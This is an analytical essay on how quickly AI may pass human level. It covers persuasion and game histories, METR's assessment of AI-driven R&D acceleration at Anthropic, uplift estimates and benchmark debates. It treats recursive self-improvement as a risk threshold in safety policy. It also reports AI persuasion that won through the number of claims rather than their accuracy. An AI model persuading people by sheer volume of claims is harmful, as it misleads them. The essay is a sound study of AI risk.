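Earlier AI systems had failed to match professional debaters. Judging by when the researchers followed up with participants, about half of the policy conversations had taken place by November 2025, so AI was probably ahead of champion debaters by the end of that year.

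AI's lead over the debaters came from its speed. It normally wrote about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write at human speed and length, it only tied with the debaters, who had already practised against it for two sessions. AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed, compared with 12 when slowed down. The number of claims was a better predictor of a conversation's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims.

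This is a modest case of what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence, rather than quality superintelligence. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The experiments also tested written conversations between strangers, so they don't show that AI could out-negotiate a diplomat or win over a hostile colleague.

### Driving

AI has taken much longer to learn to drive than most people do. In 2005, five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA, the research agency of the US military. Fifteen years later, Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona. In November 2025, Elon Musk apparently admitted that Tesla still hadn't solved driving without human supervision, according to *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall*.

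A self-driving car can't learn from millions of real crashes, and simulators may leave out the rare situations that cause them. Measuring success is also slow, because American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per hundred million miles, and a company has to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that its cars have fewer. Household robots face a similar problem, because every real attempt takes time and can break something.

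Genewein and colleagues leave forecasts about general robotics out of their paper. Superintelligence only requires excellence at cognitive tasks, so it could exist even if robots were still clumsy.

### What the fast fields have in common

Chess, Go and theorem proving all have answers that a computer can check. With a checker, a company can use more computing power to get correct answers even if its AI is usually wrong. Suppose an AI finds a correct proof once in a thousand independent attempts. If the company runs 5,000 attempts, it has a 99% chance of getting at least one correct proof, and the checker will identify it. Without a checker, somebody would have to read all 5,000 attempts to find it.

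Practice is also easy in these fields. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who wins. An AI can attempt a proof as often as a company can afford, and a failed attempt harms nobody. An AI can also learn from centuries of published mathematics. According to a number theorist whom Torres cites, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

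None of these advantages guarantees that AI will quickly become much better than people. Anyone with a computer can check the solutions on a record elliptic curve, yet people soon retook the record from AI. AI also doesn't need all of these advantages. No program can check whether an argument will change someone's mind, but AI models had learned from enormous amounts of written argument and could produce facts faster than any debater.

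### What the histories can show about a general takeoff

These histories show that AI can go from the level of the best people to clearly beyond them within months, but this may not be typical, because the fast fields are the easiest to find. A field where AI is still below human level can't be included in an average, because the time it will take isn't known yet. If AI has passed the best people in three fields out of ten, and took one, two and eight years to pull clearly ahead, the average of under four years leaves out the other seven.

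The same bias exists within mathematics. Erdős posed thousands of questions. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that mathematicians are studying what makes them unusual in order to understand how AI might change the rest of the subject. Results on other kinds of problems could come more slowly.

Superintelligence has to surpass humans in nearly every field, so how soon it follows human-level AI will depend on how quickly AI can surpass them in the fields where its progress is slow. Its progress in chess and Go is little evidence of how long that will take.

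The newer histories are more relevant in that they involve general models. A chess program could only play chess, while Claude models took part in the persuasion experiments, the search for elliptic curves and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. When a company improves a general model, it can make progress in many fields at once, including some that nobody has targeted.

These histories could also make a takeoff look slower than it would be, because people did nearly all the research that produced the advances. Chess programs took about eight years to go from matching the best human player to clearly surpassing the best human player. If automated researchers had made that progress ten times as fast, it would have taken about ten months.

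## What is measured inside AI companies

AI already does part of the research that improves AI, so people can measure how much it helps instead of only modelling it. The best data are inside AI companies, which use stronger models than they sell. Until late 2026, the public had to rely mostly on what those companies chose to report, as Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

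### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's team, equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and its analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The team did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

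Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the information could help other AI developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on some of the points that matter most. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but got free use of the company's models. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

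The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

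Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The measured acceleration also depends on the chosen starting date. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives the company's calculations from the spring of 2026. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before if the acceleration began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times as fast if it began with Claude Opus 4.6, because the second calculation fits a line through very few models. METR had more recent data, including scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz explains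 that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. Including the unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a single jump less likely.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably had more influence in late 2025. It is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues arrived at.

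The 80% is harder to assess than the acceleration, because Anthropic removed the reasons for that figure. A near-doubling can also have other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, when AI could do little research. That acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. A similar change in training methods could explain part of the later acceleration.

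According to METR, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Anthropic's private estimate of the speed-up from AI was close to METR's. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up in its public report in August, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the unpublished version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

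The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a warning threshold. The company reaches the threshold when its models improve at twice their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since told investors that it may soon reach the threshold.

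### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more, because that work is only one of the inputs to progress. Cotra (2026) calculates the size of this speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

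Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling total progress means going from two units a year to four. If training compute still contributes one, better algorithms have to contribute three, so algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of the earlier progress, it would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 is reasonable, but uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

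Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' labour and the compute they use for experiments. If the two are equally important, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of each. Making progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour, if experiment compute stays on its old trend.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic has gone through about two years' worth of ideas in one year while hiring at roughly its old rate, so AI has to make up the difference. Cotra guesses that this raises the necessary uplift to about tenfold by October 2026, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

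A tenfold uplift here means that each researcher gets as much done as if they could think, read, write and hold meetings ten times as fast. This is different from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt calls this serial labour acceleration, and estimates that doubling overall progress requires a serial acceleration of about fivefold. This is at the lower end of the range Cotra reaches before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

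The result is very sensitive to the first number because the derivation squares any error in it. The table repeats the calculation for METR's two main estimates, assuming that algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| | If overall progress doubled | If it became 1.4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up in algorithmic progress | 3 | 1.8 |
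| Labour uplift needed at first | 9 | 3.2 |

If Cotra is right, some assumptions in earlier models look conservative. Davidson and Houlden assumed that fully automating AI research would make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast. Anthropic would already be at the low end of that range, even though people still choose the experiments.

A tenfold uplift still might not be enough for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a self-sustaining loop would have required a roughly tenfold uplift by the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had stronger models by October, which raises the required uplift, so Cotra's estimate puts the company near or below that threshold. But Cotra notes that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

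### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but later had second thoughts. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people have read too much into the assessment, partly because it concerns only the automation of AI research and can't show whether the resulting AI would excel in other fields.

Another is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as the trend predicts, Greenblatt's model implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, with no change in how much AI helps. Tadepalli thinks some increase of this kind is extremely likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In Cotra's simple version, labour and experiment compute multiply, so doubling the compute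 would halve the labour needed for the same progress, from nine times to 4.5 times.

This is a strong objection to the tenfold figure. It matters a great deal for a software intelligence explosion, in which only the contribution from labour can grow, but less for predicting AI progress over the next year, because Anthropic can keep buying chips.

Tadepalli also finds the implied uplift implausible. Even a sevenfold uplift would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than go without its best AI. Tadepalli suspects the company's researchers would reject both trades.

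OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep using the best current AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. In the formula Tadepalli uses, losing 30% of the compute slows research by about 15%, and researchers would have to work about 1.3 times as fast to make up for it. The headcount answer also implies a speedup of about 1.3 times. That speedup would increase the overall pace of progress by only 10 to 12%.

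The survey probably underestimates AI's total effect, since it leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already gave. It also covers a different company from Anthropic, and few people have practice judging how many colleagues they would give up for a piece of software. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, but not by enough to explain most of Anthropic's acceleration.

Google DeepMind's recovery also suggests that better internal AI did not give Anthropic and OpenAI a decisive advantage. In the spring of 2026, DeepMind's best public model was far behind theirs, and many observers, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting it as a leading competitor. Its newer Gemini models have since caught up on benchmarks, even though the company had weaker internal AI.

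However, catching up is easier than leading, because a follower already knows what is possible and can copy methods that leak or appear in papers. DeepMind can also use its parent company's chips. Its recovery is therefore good evidence that AI's help hasn't given any company a lead that others can't close, but weak evidence about how much AI helps.

### Why researchers' own estimates mislead

Both the twelvefold figure and the 1.3 depend on asking people how much AI helps them, and people are bad at judging this. In the best-known demonstration, a trial in early 2025, METR randomly decided which programming tasks a group of open-source developers could use AI for, and compared how long the tasks took. AI made the developers about 20% slower, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

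The slowdown is out of date, since the tools of early 2025 were much weaker and some of the developers had little experience with them. The gap between belief and measurement is still relevant. The developers overestimated their own speed by roughly half, even though they had only just finished the work they were judging.

METR tried to repeat the trial with better AI, but could no longer get a reliable answer. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* explains that many more developers now refuse to take part, because they don't want to work without AI. Those who refuse probably include the developers who benefit most from AI, so the trial would underestimate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. A developer who runs several AI agents at once also can't easily say how long any one task took.

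Without a trial, researchers must rely on surveys. In a METR survey (2026), participants reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. Speed overstates the benefit because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, AI can write a web page in ten minutes that would have taken a programmer a day, but the programmer might never have thought the page worth a day's work. METR's own staff reported a smaller gain in value than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial.

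The twelvefold figure comes from even weaker evidence. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic staff answered informal polls on Slack by clicking an emoji to show how much the latest model had sped up their work. METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. The format may inflate them, since someone who clicks "12x" might hesitate to claim a productivity gain of 1,100%. People may also think of their best day. Tadepalli reviewed METR's assessment in eight hours with AI and thinks it would otherwise have taken a full week, a fivefold speed-up, but wouldn't claim the same for the rest of the year's work.

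Companies have relied on such surveys for decisions about safety. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used one to argue that its models were nowhere near automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since. It also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

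### What eight times as much code is worth

By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, according to Tom's Hardware. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors added about eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

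Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much the eightfold increase in code would raise research output. If researchers used to spend half their time writing code, AI doesn't help with the other half, and both kinds of work are equally important, then research output rises with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code would therefore lead to about 2.8 times as much research output.

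The estimate hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If extra code were of little use by itself, researchers would spend the time they saved on other things, and an eightfold increase in code would mean that AI had made coding more than 20 times as fast. The time freed for other work would still raise their output about 2.75-fold. If code could easily replace other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time on it, and a smaller speed-up in coding would explain the same eightfold increase.

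The bigger problem is that a line of AI-written code may be worth less than a line of human-written code. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines with AI as without it, though the sample was too small to give a precise figure. If all the extra lines were padding, and AI also helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. People also use AI to write code they barely need. For example, someone at METR used it to diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks.

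Kwa's central estimate is that AI coding tools alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive in the second quarter of 2026, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions. This would make algorithmic progress about 1.7 times as fast under the formula that Tadepalli and Greenblatt use, which gives labour a weight of 0.55. It falls between the figures of 1.3 from OpenAI's survey and 10 from Cotra, and Anthropic has released better models since. An uplift of a few times therefore seems more likely than either extreme, but nobody has measured it directly.

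Anthropic has also published test results for particular skills. Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This shows that AI can improve efficiency very quickly where it can check its own results, but it doesn't make research 52 times as fast, because the code is one small part of the work. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has audited these figures, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to sell shares to the public.

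### How much of the research AI leads

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much AI research AI performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that works like the levels for self-driving cars. At the lowest level, people do all the work, and in the middle, people and AI collaborate. At the level below full autonomy, AI leads, meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

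Campbell reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, messages and other documents for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. An error that both copies share would therefore go unnoticed. Anthropic's staff also leave fewer records of thinking or talking than of writing code.

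A share of the work is also different from a speed-up. If the 26% took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, the research would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Any larger speed-up has to come mostly from the work that people and Claude do together, where it is hardest to say who contributed what.

OpenAI has published comparable figures. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but the company didn't expect overall progress to speed up as much, because research has many other possible bottlenecks. People still set research priorities and judged which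 results were worth pursuing.

A November follow-up under the same main title measured how often the agents succeed. OpenAI reports that in October they completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

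Researchers chose to hand over these tasks, so the agents would probably do worse on a random sample of the company's work. If researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Someone also has to check which 46% succeeded. If checking a result takes an hour, an agent that succeeds at half of its three-hour tasks saves much less than half the time they would otherwise take.

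Neither company's figures cover a research programme that runs without human direction. People choose the tasks that OpenAI's agents work on, and people supervise even the work that Claude leads.

### Time horizons and why measuring is getting harder

Tests outside the companies avoid some of these problems, because every model attempts the same tasks. The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes. It then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

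An AI with a time horizon of 12 hours may need only minutes to finish a task that takes a person 12 hours, and it may still fail at some short tasks. The time horizon also doesn't measure how well the AI does jobs unlike those in the task set.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how hard it has been to predict the growth of time horizons, even for someone who follows it closely. In January 2026, the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, and Cotra expected it to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March the forecast looked far too low.

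But the 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly all the tasks in METR's set, so the result depended largely on the few remaining hard ones. For many of the longest tasks, METR had only guessed how long a person would need. Timing people on them is expensive, since one attempt at a one-month task costs a month of an expert's pay.

Equal steps in time horizon may not be equal steps in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are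 tenfold increases. METR's assumption was fairly accurate outside the 2-to-30-minute range, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

In November, METR published new results on longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

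In one of the new tasks, which resembles the work of METR's own researchers, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none useful. In another task, models rated the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results help explain why AI could write most of a company's code without making its research ten times as fast. Reinforcement learning has made models much better at coding and mathematics, but it is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because success may take months to appear and people may disagree about whether the direction has succeeded.

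These tests are weaker evidence about how long models' weakness in judgement will last. A test that every model fails can't show whether the models are getting closer, and experts have to score each answer by hand, which limits how many answers METR can collect. If judgement improves slowly, people will remain the bottleneck in AI research for years, and the uplift will level off. If it improves as quickly as coding did, the tests may give little warning.

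## Reasons to doubt that human-level AI is near

Critics see other shortcomings in current AI besides weak judgement. Some think language models will never reach human level, however well they do on benchmarks. Others think AI will get there, but years or decades later than AI companies expect. Many of their arguments imply predictions that people have since tested. By December 2026, some of those predictions had failed and others still held.

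### Understanding the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on neural networks, thinks language models are useful but can't lead to real intelligence. As Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, LeCun left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and raised a reported $1 billion for a new company. The company builds "world models", meaning AI that learns how the physical world works the way a child or animal does.

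LeCun supports this with a calculation, reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 100 terabytes. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, and its optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, for a total of about 115 terabytes. A four-year-old has therefore taken in about as much data by sight alone as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

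The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. What a child sees in one second is nearly identical to what it saw the second before, while text is the condensed result of people's thinking. People born blind develop ordinary intelligence from far less sensory data. The conclusion also applies only to text, and the leading models already learn from images and from their own attempts at tasks.

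LeCun's prediction about machines in the physical world has held up much better. At a talk in Seoul in October, reported in IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), LeCun granted that language models excel at programming and mathematics. But nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere without human help, though a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, and no robot can do a new task without training. LeCun attributes this to programs and proofs being predictable sequences, while most of the real world isn't predictable. This seems doubtful, since nobody could have predicted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Computers can also check answers easily in programming and mathematics, which would explain the same pattern.

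It is harder to say whether language models lack a world model in general, because researchers use the term for very different things, including video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict the results of actions, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). Current models can build a world model in the sense of any internal description of how an environment works, as their results on unfamiliar puzzle games show. But the term can also mean the ability to predict what happens when somebody drops a wet plate, and puzzle games provide little evidence about that.

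LeCun's objection matters less for superintelligence than for robots, because human-level AI only has to match people at cognitive tasks. Human-level AI could still take longer if many of those tasks, such as planning work on a building site, turn out to need physical intuition. But the objection gives almost no reason to expect a delay in automating AI research.

### Solving unfamiliar problems

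The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training data and badly on problems that don't. Martha Lewis and the Santa Fe Institute computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tested this claim in a 2024 study. They gave people and OpenAI's models puzzles such as "if abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?" When the researchers shuffled the alphabet, people still did well, but the models did much worse. The models had scored well on the ordinary puzzles partly because the alphabet was familiar.

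Chollet, who had argued in 2017 against an intelligence explosion, based a definition of intelligence on this concern in 2019. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that he measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by how skilled it already is. A program that needs millions of games to become highly skilled at Go is, by this measure, not very intelligent.

Chollet's benchmark, ARC-AGI, therefore gives every test-taker problems that nobody has seen before. Its designers wanted tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In the first version, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A typical task takes people about 30 seconds. The second version, from March 2025, uses the same format with harder rules and takes people about five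 minutes per task. The third, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to explore, find the goal and plan how to reach it.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, found that the best models nearly matched people on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, but with 20 to 40 times as much effort. Their scores dropped sharply on the second and third versions.

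AI systems have since scored above 90% on both later versions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in a contest on the second version, where entries must run offline, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in December 2026. On the third version, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 100%.

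The two figures for GPT-6 Astra come from different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a test. Here, the harness determined what the model could remember. The standard harness carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep. OpenAI's harness also preserved the model's earlier reasoning and condensed it when it got too long. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) treats the difference as a reason to discount the higher figure.

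That reading is too harsh. A person playing an unfamiliar game also remembers what they were thinking three moves ago, so the higher score is arguably the fairer comparison. Even the lower score would have been extraordinary in March. With the standard harness, raising the model's thinking effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With OpenAI's harness, it scored above 98% at both levels. The main obstacle was memory, and a change of settings overcame it without a new kind of AI.

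So the prediction that language models can't solve novel abstract puzzles is wrong, but Mitchell's question about how they solve them remains. OpenAI could have trained its model on thousands of similar games, and outsiders can't rule this out because companies don't publish their training data. A new benchmark would help, and Chollet's group designs one each time AI succeeds on the last. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes the planned fourth version as a test of open-ended innovation. Replacing the tests fits the purpose of the series, which is to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, though it can look like moving the goalposts. ARC Prize expects to need new tests for as long as it can find a gap.

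Marcus has long argued that AI needs both neural networks and symbolic reasoning, which means reasoning with explicit rules that it can combine and check. Some of the ARC results support this. Case and Danger wrote a program with no neural network that scored 13% on public tasks from the second version of ARC, for less than a hundredth of a cent per task. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it scored about 32% on the contest's leaderboard, more than the neural system had scored alone. ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements, in a shorthand it made up. Symbolic reasoning does seem to help, but a language model can learn it without anyone building it in separately.

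Chollet and Marcus have both made stronger claims than they would need to make today. In 2024, Chollet said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the whole field into language models. That remark predates the models that did well on Chollet's own tests, though TechRadar republished it in October 2026 in a piece by Afifi-Sabet. Marcus's latest essay, *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), is mostly about money. Marcus writes that language models are still unreliable and that studies show companies getting little return on them. He allows that things may be improving, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions invested.

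Even if AI systems do well on puzzles, human-level AI could be delayed if investors stopped funding ever larger purchases of chips. Effective compute would then grow at a fraction of its recent pace, and companies would have to rely on better algorithms.

### Learning on the job

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, called language models a dead end in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, because they learn to imitate what people write and then stop learning. Animals keep learning from the results of their actions for as long as they live. A language model's internal numbers are fixed when a company releases it, so whatever it works out during one conversation is gone in the next.

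If the inability to learn on the job is a serious limitation, an AI employee should be no better after six months than on its first day. A new human employee is often not much use in the first week, but learns what the boss dislikes, which database has errors and whom to ask. An AI that can't learn this way would do well on tests made of short, self-contained tasks but disappoint the people who hire it.

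The best evidence so far covers only learning within a single task. In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that its GPT-5.6 Sol could solve long-standing problems in mathematics but did badly on the games in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor results to the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move. Keeping the reasoning tripled the score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when its reasoning was kept.

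This weakens Sutton's argument, since a model that remembers its own reasoning can learn an unfamiliar game without any change to its internal numbers. But a job lasts for years, much longer than a game, which takes hours at most. An agent can write itself notes, and a company can train its next model on records of the last one's work, but it is unknown whether these methods can match the experience of a good employee. To find out, somebody would have to keep one agent in the same job for months and compare its later work with its earlier work.

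In 2025, Patel argued that human-level AI wasn't near because models can't learn a job the way people do. But Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Andrew Barto, who shared a Turing Award with Sutton for reinforcement learning, wrote with Chan and other researchers that an intelligence explosion deserves urgent preparation.

Even if Sutton is right, the limitation would hold AI back less in AI research than in most jobs. AI companies, unlike hospitals or law firms, release new models every few months, so lessons from one model's work there can go into the next one's training fairly soon.

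### Long and loosely defined work

In lectures in 2023, LeCun argued that language models would fail at long tasks. A model writes one token at a time, and each token has some chance of being a mistake from which the answer can't recover. If that chance is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right (0.999^1000), and an answer of 10,000 tokens has about a 1 in 22,000 chance.

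Models now routinely produce far longer correct answers. The argument assumes that a mistake can't be undone, but developers have trained models to notice their errors and go back. Models have also improved at the video game Slay the Spire, in which an early blunder can ruin a run many decisions later. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

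A narrower version of the objection is still strong. AI does much worse when nobody has specified exactly what a good result would be, and most paid work is like this. Several groups now test AI on such work:

- The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real projects that freelancers had completed for clients, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) describes the test and its results up to July.
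- Epoch AI gave models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee.
- ORGWorld simulates nine-hour workdays in which an agent has to handle changing responsibilities and follow an organisation's rules, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).
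- APEX-Agents consists of tasks in investment banking, law and consulting that take people several hours. The results appear in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

| Test | Best model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% |
| ORGWorld | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.6% of workdays completed |
| Epoch AI's own work | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 65% of the criteria met |
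| Remote Labor Index | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% of projects acceptable |

The figures aren't directly comparable. The Remote Labor Index result is the oldest, and many of its projects involve 3D models, video or sound, which AI systems trained mostly on text handle poorly. Still, AI scored lowest on the Remote Labor Index, and of these tests it comes closest to measuring whether a customer would pay for the work.

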